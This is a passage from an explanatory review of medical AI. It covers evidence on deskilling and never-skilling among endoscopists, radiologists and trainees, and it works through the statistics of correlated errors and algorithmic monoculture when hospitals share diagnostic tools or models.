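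The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when endoscopists do better than expected and falls when they do worse. Endoscopists whose detection rate was at least 25% before the tool was introduced improved over the three years, even in examinations without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change in examinations without the tool.

Regression to the mean makes the result for the stronger group more convincing, because people selected for high scores tend to do slightly worse later. But some people in the weaker group should have improved by chance, which could hide a small decline. The study also had no group of endoscopists who never used the tool, and three years is long enough for people to improve through ordinary practice. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study the first robust evidence that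 long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but acknowledges that it included no beginners and that the researchers included developers of the tool.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter from February 2026, gives a less reassuring interpretation of the same data. Endoscopists working without the tool found significantly more adenomas of 6–9 mm, adenomas of at least 10 mm and adenomas with high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells), and they found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter proposes that CAD distracts endoscopists by drawing their attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a steady adenoma detection rate could hide a decline in the detection of dangerous growths.

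The letter is about what endoscopists miss while the tool is on, so it is not evidence of deskilling. Invasive cancers are also usually large enough to be hard to overlook. The centre did not assign patients to rooms at random, so patients with a higher risk of cancer may have ended up more often in rooms without the tool. Randomised evidence does not support such a large effect. Zhou cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in which endoscopists found advanced growths or cancer in 12.7% of patients with CAD and 11.5% without it. The letter's explanation could still be true of this centre or this tool, but the room assignment is at least as likely a cause.

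*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without CAD, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers measured how often endoscopists found at least one growth of 5 mm or more, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

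| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced endoscopists while it was on. After its removal, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The less experienced group's rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because three endoscopists with low rates did few examinations in the last phase. The rate for the other four rose from 37.5% to 38.8%.

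These endoscopists also had no comparison group. By the last phase, the less experienced ones were on average nearly two years into the study, and would normally have improved in that time. Their flat result could therefore mean that the tool had no effect, or that they learned less than they would have without it. For the experienced group, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A modest decline would be consistent with both the Polish and the Norwegian results.

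Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two. They tested endoscopists after the tool was withdrawn, while the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days, so the decline in Poland could fade once people stop using the tool. But the Japanese centre also used the tool for only some patients throughout the study, and its detection rate without the tool did not fall.

How much the endoscopists relied on the tool may matter more. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, mid-career ones used the tool as a safety net, and most late-career ones had stopped using it because they found the false alarms distracting. Someone who ignores a tool is unlikely to lose skill because of it. The experienced Norwegians found no more growths with CAD than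 without it, so they may not have relied on it enough for their results to be a good test of deskilling.

### Radiologists who reread the same scans

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* compared three readings of the same 980 chest CT scans, so a change in patients cannot explain its results. Three senior radiologists had read the scans before their department introduced AI. After about 26 months of routine use, they stopped using the tool and reread their own scans without it. They read them again after three months without AI.

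They reported at least one lung nodule (a small spot that is occasionally an early cancer) in 37.8% of scans at first, 26.5% just after they stopped using the tool, and 43.2% three months later. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less. The drop is larger than the one in Poland. The recovery suggests that the drop came more from a lapsed habit of attention, which returned with practice, than from a lost ability.

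But the study had no independent check on which nodules were real, so nobody knows whether the radiologists missed more nodules or reported fewer doubtful ones. The first readings were reports for patients, while the later ones were for research, when a radiologist may not bother to mention a tiny spot. The last figure is also higher than the first, so something other than the tool must have affected how readily they reported nodules. A comparison group that reread scans on the same schedule without ever having used AI would have shown how much of the change came from rereading.

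### Trainees

Never-skilling is plausible. In the Journal of Medical Internet Research, Cottingham (2026) describes three ways it could happen, as proposed by Liu and colleagues. Students may never learn to reason through a case because the AI supplies the answer, may not learn when an answer needs checking, and may stop monitoring their own reasoning. There is much less evidence that this is happening. According to Developments Today, a recent perspective paper on never-skilling cites learning theory and early warning signs as reasons for concern, but does not claim direct evidence from medical education.

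Most trials with trainees measure performance while the tool is on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. CAD raised the adenoma detection rate by about seven percentage points but made no detectable difference for advanced adenomas. None of the five trials tested the endoscopists afterwards without the tool. Altal and colleagues call CAD's effect on trainees' later ability to work independently the most important question these trials leave unanswered. They compare CAD with simulators, which educators judge by whether the skill carries over to real patients rather than by how well trainees do on the simulator.

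In a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis, He, Li and colleagues (2025) varied whether 336 medical students had AI during training, during the diagnostic task, or both. Each use improved diagnosis independently, and students who had AI at both stages were the most accurate. The benefit of training with AI is evidence against the simplest version of never-skilling, in which any help from AI during training leaves students worse off. A single experiment cannot show what several years of training with a tool would do.

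*Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, another controlled study, from 2026, tested AI guidance for learning robot-assisted suturing on a training model. One group practised with AI that displayed the path an expert would take. In the last of three test sessions without guidance, this group outperformed the control group on six key measures. The difference between suturing and diagnosis probably matters here, because trainees shown the right path still have to make every movement themselves, while a student who reads a diagnosis from an LLM can skip working it out.

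Experiments outside medicine have found harm when AI lets learners skip the work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises several of them. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with unrestricted access to generative AI did better on mathematics practice problems but worse than a control group when they later worked alone. A version designed as a tutor largely removed the harm. Liu and colleagues found that after people briefly used AI for mathematics or reading, they gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work without it immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library, though the way they used the help seemed to matter.

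The suturing guide and the mathematics tutor left learners to do the work and did little harm to their later performance, whereas unrestricted help that produced the answer did harm it. A CAD tool may fall in between. It shows where to look, so a trainee could learn from the marks what a flat adenoma looks like, or could learn to wait for a mark. Early-career endoscopists, who respond to every alert according to Barkun and colleagues, are the most exposed to either effect. Trials could settle this with existing methods if they tested trainees without the tool at the end.

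### Why lost skill matters for safety

Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and may spend the attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who no longer has to search every frame of the video for growths could take more care to expose the bowel folds that hide them, but the Polish study did not measure whether endoscopists did this. Van de Sande and colleagues warn that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the human skills needed when the tool is "absent, degraded, or misleading".

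The harm differs greatly between these situations. Suppose patients have 1,000 adenomas and the tool marks 900 of them. With the tool, the endoscopist removes all 900 and also finds a share of the 100 it misses. Without the tool, the endoscopist finds that same share of all 1,000. The table shows what happens if the share drops from 70% to 55%, a relative fall of about a fifth, similar to the one in Poland.

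| | Endoscopist finds 70% alone | Endoscopist finds 55% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas missed with the tool working | 30 | 45 |
| Adenomas missed with the tool off | 300 | 450 |

With the tool working, the loss of skill leads to 15 more missed adenomas, and detection falls only from 97% to 95.5%, which a department could easily mistake for chance. With the tool off, the same loss leads to 150 more missed adenomas. In practice, the tool would tend to miss difficult adenomas, so the endoscopist would catch fewer than 70% of those even before losing any skill. *AI as Teammate* argues that deskilling is the easiest of the three problems to detect because it shows up in assessments that clinicians used to pass, but this is true only if someone still assesses them without the tool.

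The 15 extra misses are failures of the human check on the tool. They resemble overreliance, since in both cases the endoscopist overlooks a growth that the tool did not mark, but the remedy may differ. A reminder to search the whole screen might help an endoscopist who still has the skill but has stopped looking, while one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma could follow that advice and still miss it. The loss of skill would also matter more if the tool got worse. For example, if an update made the tool miss 200 adenomas instead of 100, the endoscopist who finds 70% alone would miss 60 in total, and the one who finds 55% would miss 90.

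When the tool is down, clinicians immediately have to work at their unaided level. If the radiologists who reread their chest scans really did see less after giving up AI, they recovered within three months, but an outage may last only hours or days. *AI as Teammate* describes practice without the tool as the most straightforward remedy in principle. Such practice can restore a skill that a clinician once had, but a clinician who has used the tool since the first day of training may have no earlier skill to restore.

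## How correlated errors differ from scattered mistakes

Two groups of hospitals can have the same error rate but very different risks, depending on how the errors are spread. Errors are correlated if they occur in the same cases, or the same kind of case, more often than would happen by chance given the individual error rates. Correlation doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it affects how many happen at once and how many a second doctor will catch.

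### The same average with a different risk

Suppose 1,000 patients have an unusual form of a disease, and they go to 100 hospitals, ten to each. If doctors miss each patient independently with a probability of 10%, they will miss about 100 in total, give or take 10. (The 10 is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a result strays from its average.)

Now suppose that all 100 hospitals use the same tool and every doctor defers to it. The tool has a 10% chance of missing every case of this form of the disease, perhaps because its developers had no examples to train it on, and a 90% chance of recognising every case. The expected number of missed patients is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

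Real clinicians do not defer completely. In the experiments where the AI's output was wrong, they abandoned roughly 15% to 45% of their correct answers. In a milder version of the example, doctors miss 5% of these patients if the tool works and 55% if it cannot detect their condition, so the average miss rate is again 10%.

| | Missed if the tool works | Missed if the tool is blind | Expected number missed | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 500 missed |
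|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared tool | – | – | 100 | 9.5 | Practically zero |
| Shared tool, partial deference | 50 | 550 | 100 | 150 | 10% |
| Shared tool, full deference | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 10% |

The 10% chance reflects what people don't know about the tool. Once the hospitals have installed it, it either detects the disease or doesn't. Anyone who knew that it missed the disease could predict the number of missed cases quite precisely, and would switch it off.

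### Variance and the effective number

A general formula covers all three rows. Let N be the number of patients, p the probability that doctors miss any one of them, and r the correlation between the outcomes of any two patients. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is

variance of the number missed = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

If r is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the formula gives the ordinary variance for independent events. If r is 1, all patients have the same outcome. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the bracket, known as the design effect, to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, in which people from the same cluster tend to resemble one another.

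To find r, compare how often doctors miss both of two patients with how often they would do so by chance:

r = [P(both missed) − p²] / [p (1 − p)]

With partial deference, the probability that doctors miss both cases is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325, compared with 0.01 if their errors were independent. The correlation is therefore (0.0325 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.25. The variance is 90 × 250.75, or about 22,600, which gives the standard deviation of 150 in the table.

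The effective number expresses the same thing as a sample size:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

For 100 patients and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.05), or about 17, so the miss rate varies as much as it would among 17 independent patients. The same formula gives the number of independent opinions that N doctors judging one patient are worth. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses it this way for repeated yes-or-no judgements by a model.

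| Correlation | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however large N becomes. A small correlation therefore barely reduces the effective number for two doctors but greatly reduces it for a thousand. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine LLMs that classified pairs of sentences and found that together they were worth about two independent judges.

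The formula assumes that every pair of hospitals has roughly the same correlation. In practice, hospitals form clusters, because those that use the same tool will share more errors than those that use competing tools. If 50 hospitals defer completely to one tool and 50 to another, and the two tools err independently, the effective number is two, and adding more hospitals to either cluster does not raise it.

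### Two readers and the cancers they both miss

Correlation also determines how much a second reader is worth. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and a programme recalls every woman whom either one flags. The programme misses a cancer only if both radiologists miss it:

P(both miss) = p² + r p (1 − p)

| Correlation | Cancers both miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second finds |
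|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two radiologists each miss 20% of cancers and their errors are independent, the pair misses 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 12%, although each radiologist still misses 20%. A weaker second reader whose errors are independent of the first's can therefore be the better choice. If that reader misses 30% of cancers, the pair misses 6%.

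Data from the British CAD trial allow a similar calculation for a person and a machine. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) compared the software's output with the decisions of readers who had not seen it. The readers missed 24.7% of cancers and the software failed to mark 25%. If these errors had been independent, the reader and the software would have missed the same cancer in about 6% of readings. They did so in 14.3% (427 of 2,994), which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

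This overlap limited what CAD could achieve. A reader who recalled every cancer they had found without CAD, plus every one the software marked correctly, would still have missed 14.3% of the cancers. The actual readers missed 24.2% with CAD.

Accurate readers agree mainly because both are right, so their rate of agreement is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, therefore focuses on how often accurate models are wrong together.

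### Why hard cases correlate errors

The readers in that comparison had not seen the software's output, so deference cannot explain the correlation of 0.43. Reliability engineers encountered the same problem in software. A company may have separate teams write several versions of a program for a critical system, hoping that one will work when another fails. Airbus has done this for flight control.

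Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately developed versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). Groups of three versions that took the majority answer were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a repetition with 48 programs written by AI coding agents also found substantial shared failure.

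Eckhardt and Lee explained such results with a simple model. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions developed separately fail independently on any given input, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams never communicated. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, the average failure probability is 0.0058. If failures were independent, the probability that both versions fail would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.00003. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher.

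Some cancers are harder to detect than others, too. Suppose that 80 of 100 cancers are easy and radiologists miss 5% of them, while 20 are hard and radiologists miss 80%. Each radiologist misses 4 easy cancers and 16 hard ones, or 20 in all. Of the 100 cancers, two radiologists who never confer will on average both miss 13 (0.2 easy and 12.8 hard), compared with 4 if all cancers were equally difficult. The correlation between their misses is 0.56.

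Whether this counts as too much correlation depends on the comparison. Across all 100 cancers, the two radiologists' errors are strongly correlated, but among the hard cancers alone, or the easy ones alone, they are independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on the choice of baseline, models and cases. The cause of the correlation makes no difference to a patient whose cancer both radiologists miss, but it matters for the remedy, because separating the readers more strictly cannot remove a correlation that arises from some cancers being harder to detect.

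Two readers who find different cancers hard can miss fewer cancers together than two readers whose errors are independent. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to software versions built by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. Suppose a tool, like the radiologist, misses 80% of its 20 hard cancers and 5% of the rest, but none of its hard cancers are hard for the radiologist. Each still misses 20 cancers, but fewer than 2 of these are the same. Alberdi and colleagues suggest tuning CAD to be more sensitive to the cancers that readers tend to miss, even if its average accuracy does not improve. Whether developers could do this depends on how freely they can adjust the software.

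Littlewood and colleagues point out that copying a program also copies its design faults, so every copy fails on the same inputs. A hospital that installs the same tool as its neighbour gets a useful product, but not an independent check on the neighbour's diagnoses.

### The radiologist and the tool as a redundant pair

A radiologist using CAD has some protection against error, because either one may find a cancer that the other misses. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models the pair in two ways.

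Their parallel model assumes that the radiologist and the software search separately, after which the radiologist judges everything that either has found. The search fails only if both overlook the cancer:

P(both overlook it) = P(tool overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same cancers are hard for both the radiologist and the software, and negative if each tends to find cancers the other misses. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this model fits real use, because seeing the software's marks may change how a radiologist judges a feature.

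Their sequential model therefore allows for any influence of the tool on the reader:

P(reader misses) = P(miss | tool right) × P(tool right) + P(miss | tool wrong) × P(tool wrong)

Here P(miss | tool wrong) is the probability that the reader misses a cancer that the tool has also missed. Let t be the difference between P(miss | tool wrong) and P(miss | tool right). The formula then becomes

P(reader misses) = P(miss | tool right) + t × P(tool wrong)

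If t is 0, readers do equally well whether the tool is right or wrong. If t is 1, they are right exactly when the tool is right, which is what full deference produces. Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with invented but realistic figures:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cancers | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses if the tool is right | 14% | 40% |
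| Reader misses if the tool is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| t | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If the tool missed 90% fewer easy cancers, the reader would still miss 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the reader's miss rate to 17.1%, although they make up only a tenth of all cancers. Even with a perfect tool, the reader would miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

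t can be high even when readers don't defer to the software. In the British trial, readers who had not seen the software's output missed 57% of the cancers it missed and 14% of those it marked correctly, so t, the difference between the two rates, was 0.43. When readers could see the output, t rose only to 0.47, so most of it came from cancers that were hard for both the readers and the software.

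Deferring to the tool can add to this overlap, as Alberdi's experiment with unmarked cancers suggested. To illustrate the effect on the pair, we can assume that the tool and the unaided reader each miss 20 of the same 100 cancers.

| What links their errors | Cancers both miss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| Some cancers are hard for both (correlation of 0.5) | 12 |
| The same, and the reader gives up 45% of right answers when the tool is wrong | About 16 |
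| The reader always follows the tool | 20 |

The 45% is the loss measured in the Nottingham mammography study. The human check is weakest when the tool misses a cancer. In the third row, a reader working alone would have found 8 of the 20 cancers that the tool missed, but a reader using the tool finds only 4 or 5.

Some of this loss could occur before the reader looks at the marks. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, suggests that readers who know they will see CAD's marks may initially recall fewer doubtful cases and wait to see whether CAD marks them. If CAD misses the cancer, no mark appears. These readers could truthfully say that they had never reversed a decision to recall because of CAD.

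### A second opinion from the same tool

A patient who still feels ill after an all-clear may go to another hospital. Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer and an AI tool marks it in 800 of them. Clinicians using the tool miss 5% of the marked cancers and 70% of the unmarked ones, or 40 + 140 = 180. Without the tool, they would miss 15% of the first group and 45% of the second, or 120 + 90 = 210, so the tool is worth having.

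The 180 patients with missed cancers now go to a second hospital. We assume that the same tool gives the same output there and that the new clinician does not know the earlier diagnosis.

| Second hospital | Cancers still missed, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Same tool | 100 (56%) |
| No tool | 69 (38%) |
| Different tool, equally accurate, with independent errors | 32 (18%) |

A clinician without the tool is less accurate on average but gives these patients a better second opinion. Most of them are in this group because the tool failed to mark their cancer, and seeing its output again can only mislead the next clinician in the same way. The figure for a different tool is a best case, since some cancers would probably be hard for both tools to detect.

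Agreement between hospitals can also give false reassurance. In the earlier example of the breathless man, the chance of a clot was 20% before the scan and 1.3% after the tool flagged nothing. If a second tool with independent errors also flagged nothing, the chance would fall to 0.07%. If the second hospital uses the same tool and gets the same result, the chance remains 1.3%. A doctor who mistakes the repeated result for independent evidence will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 19.

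A second scan is never quite the same as the first. The patient lies differently, the scanner may be another model, and a tumour may have grown. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by Ammann and Knight in which a program that had failed received a slightly altered input. The chance that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A tool that missed a tumour because of a blurred edge may well find it on the next image, but a tool that has never learned to recognise that type of tumour will probably miss it again.

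### Noticing the error and correcting it

Hospitals often discover a problem by comparing themselves with others. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with an unusual form of a disease, suppose that each of the 100 hospitals has chosen its own tool, and one tool in ten cannot detect that form. About ten hospitals will miss all of their patients with it, while the other 90 will find all of theirs. Those ten could notice that neighbouring hospitals diagnose a form of the disease that they never do. If all 100 hospitals share a tool that cannot detect it, they will miss every patient, and the disease will look rarer than it is.

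Other evidence could still reveal the error, such as a drop in diagnoses after the tool arrives, patients returning with advanced disease, or hospitals without the tool still finding cases. But each hospital in the example has only ten such patients, too few to show a clear pattern, so someone would have to pool the hospitals' records.

Average accuracy does not reveal whether different models fail the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained groups of models either on the same data or on separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models that shared data generally failed more of the same people. In experiments with US census data, shared failures were more concentrated on particular individuals than on racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss them. To detect them, an investigator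 has to link each person's results across organisations, which privacy rules may prevent.

The researchers call a person whom every decision-maker fails a systemic failure, and they measure the excess as

observed rate of systemic failure / rate expected if errors were independent

A ratio of 1 means that shared errors are no more common than they would be if the errors were independent. The ratio is 12% / 4% = 3 for the two radiologists with a correlation of 0.5, and about 2.3 for the readers and CAD in the British trial. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) compares commercial AI systems and reports that some people are failed by all of them. In medicine, such a patient could go from hospital to hospital and receive the same wrong answer each time, while an average patient does well everywhere.

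One large advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can repair every site, whereas 100 different mistakes at 100 hospitals must each be found and fixed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that one shared algorithm may also make faults easier to detect, because outcomes depend directly on it rather than on many interacting algorithms. Their main example is hiring, but a manufacturer that receives reports from 100 hospitals could likewise see a pattern that no single hospital can.

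The value of this advantage depends on how soon someone notices the fault. Suppose 1,000 patients with the unusual disease arrive every year. Scattered errors cause about 100 misses a year until the doctors or their tools improve. A shared tool with a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it miss every case also causes 100 expected misses a year if doctors always defer to it. If the manufacturer corrects the fault after six months, the expected total is 50, with none after that. If nobody notices for five years, the expected total is 500, the same as for scattered errors, but there is a 10% chance of 5,000 misses.

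A correction can also do harm. Littlewood and colleagues warn that changing a program may introduce a new fault that could do any amount of damage, so a cautious assessor treats the corrected program as a new one. An update sent to every hospital can fix one blind spot and create another at all of them on the same day.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term draws on farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone grows the same crop. The analogy suggests that a shared algorithm is better in normal times and dangerous only when something unexpected happens.

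*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even in normal times. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, using either their own imperfect rankings or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas using its own ranking would give the remaining candidates a fresh assessment. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

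The theorem does not apply directly to diagnosis, because hospitals do not compete for a limited supply of correct diagnoses. However, a similar conflict of interest could arise. Each hospital has good reason to buy the most accurate tool available, but if they all buy the same one, patients lose the independent assessment that a second hospital used to provide.

Bommasani and colleagues widened the definition of monoculture to include systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks). Two hospitals could therefore be part of a monoculture even if they buy from competing companies. The results on foundation models were mixed. In one test on photographs, models trained separately from scratch had more failures in common than models built on the same foundation, so sharing a component does not always increase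 shared errors.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture is as harmful as its critics suppose, but their argument is weaker for medicine than for hiring. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants end up without one whether firms use one algorithm or many, though not necessarily the same people. In medicine, no quota limits how many patients can receive a correct diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if applicants only have to exceed a fixed score, a variety of algorithms gives more people a chance of success, but they argue that in hiring this amounts to assuming extra jobs. A diagnostic tool that flags every scan above a fixed threshold is much like the fixed-score case, and a patient with cancer may need only one hospital to find it.

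Independent errors make false alarms more likely for healthy patients. If someone without the disease visits two hospitals whose tools each have 95% specificity, the risk of at least one false alarm is 5% if the tools are identical and 9.75% if their errors are independent. Using different tools detects more disease, but it also leads to further tests for more healthy people.

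## Whether different AI models fail on the same patients

The less the tools' errors overlap, the more patients would gain if hospitals bought them from different developers. Most studies that have measured this overlap found that different models shared fewer failures than copies of one model, but more than they would if their errors were independent.

### Image models with a shared encoder

Many medical image models have two parts. An encoder turns the image into a long list of numbers that describe its shapes and textures, and a smaller final part turns those numbers into an answer. Training a good encoder takes many images, so developers often download one that someone else trained and add their own final part. A hospital that buys from two competing companies may not know that their products share an encoder.

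Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested whether different models do poorly on the same images. They used 11 publicly available encoders for segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small final part on top of it four times, from different random starting points. For every test image, they calculated each model's Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model's outline overlaps with the reference outline. They then correlated the scores of each pair of models across the images.

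Some pairs shared a checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained encoder) or used two sizes of the same encoder that its developers released together. The table compares these pairs with all others.

| Structure outlined | Test images | Correlation, same checkpoint or release | Correlation, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyp | 120 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Left ventricle of the heart | 977 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
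| Brain tumour | 3,365 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Optic cup (in the eye) | 95 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Optic disc (in the eye) | 95 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

Models with different encoders made more varied errors, but how much this helped depended heavily on the task. Choi and colleagues also calculated the effective number for groups of four different encoders, counting an outline as a failure if its score was in the lowest third for that task. On average, four encoders were equivalent to 1.56 independent ones for polyps and 2.92 for the optic disc, with the other tasks in between.

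Choosing encoders from different families did not solve the problem. In a further test on seven tasks, the researchers repeatedly split the data in two, used one half to pick the most accurate encoders from four different families, and checked them on the other half. In 910 of 1,400 splits, the four were equivalent to fewer than two independent encoders.

Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the encoder on images for their own task, made the models more alike on the optic cup. The correlation between different encoders rose from 0.31 to 0.58 or 0.66, depending on the training settings, and the effective number of four encoders fell from 2.42 to 1.75 or 1.65. A likely reason is that all the models learned from the same training images. For polyps, the effective number hardly changed. Companies that fine-tune on their own private images might avoid some of this added similarity,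 but the study did not test that.

Sharing a checkpoint made models' errors much more alike, even after the researchers adjusted for how badly other encoders did on each image, so hard images do not explain the effect.

The study also compared two published systems for outlining abdominal organs, TotalSegmentator and MRSegmentator. On 60 CT scans, three models from these systems were equivalent to only 1.07 independent models. Both systems use the same software framework, and MRSegmentator's developers trained it partly on outlines made with TotalSegmentator's help. Training on another system's output can also spread errors between products with different names.

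These results are about outlines, and a poor outline is not necessarily a missed diagnosis. Some outlines in the lowest third might be good enough for a doctor's purposes. Most of the models were also simpler than commercial products.

### Commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues reported shared failures among commercial AI systems in their 2023 paper, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. They used 11 datasets, each with results from three competing products, to compare systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that recognise spoken words, facial expressions or the tone of a written review. In every dataset, the three products all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

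On one set of spoken digits, for example, the products were wrong 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the time. All three were wrong on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

Updates did little to reduce these shared failures. When a product improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. One Amazon update corrected 78 shared failures and created 78 new ones. If diagnostic tools behave the same way, rising accuracy may mostly help patients whom another tool would have diagnosed correctly.

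Toups and colleagues reanalysed 656 photographs of skin lesions with known biopsy results. Two AI models, published in 2017 and 2020, and two dermatologists had judged whether each lesion was malignant. The models failed together more often than chance would predict, but the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more. Both dermatologists were wrong on 155 images (24%), about twice as many as if their errors were independent. Much of the models' overlap was on images that people found difficult. On the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together no more often than chance would predict.

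However, the models' shared failures varied with skin tone. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin than they would have if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest skin. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. With only two models and two doctors, this is weak evidence about AI and dermatologists in general, but it shows that a second model can help some groups of patients less than others.

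Evidence on the imaging products that hospitals buy is more limited. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* compared two commercial tools for finding lung nodules on CT scans, with sensitivities of 87% and 86%. Both mainly missed ground-glass opacities, which are faint, hazy patches. The researchers report that up to 34% of these are malignant if they persist, compared with 7% of solid nodules. A hospital that switched from one tool to the other would have kept the same weakness.

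*Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* ran three commercial tools on the same scans and found that they did not consistently detect the same nodules. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* shows an X-ray on which one vendor's tool marked a nodule behind the heart and another vendor's did not. Some of the disagreement may come from different default thresholds. Tools can disagree about many ordinary nodules and still all tend to miss the same type. No independent reader reviewed all the scans in the three-tool study, so nobody knows how many nodules all three tools missed.

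### LLMs that give the same wrong answer

Two LLMs can both misdiagnose a patient without naming the same disease, since there are many possible wrong diagnoses. Different answers give a doctor who consults both models a reason to look further, which the doctor lacks if both name the same wrong disease.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions about many subjects. They used results from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

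| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison. Exam writers try to include tempting wrong options, so even two students who had never met would agree on wrong answers more often than chance. But agreement varied between pairs of models. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about two percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect there, with the rate about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or a basic design mattered slightly more than accuracy.

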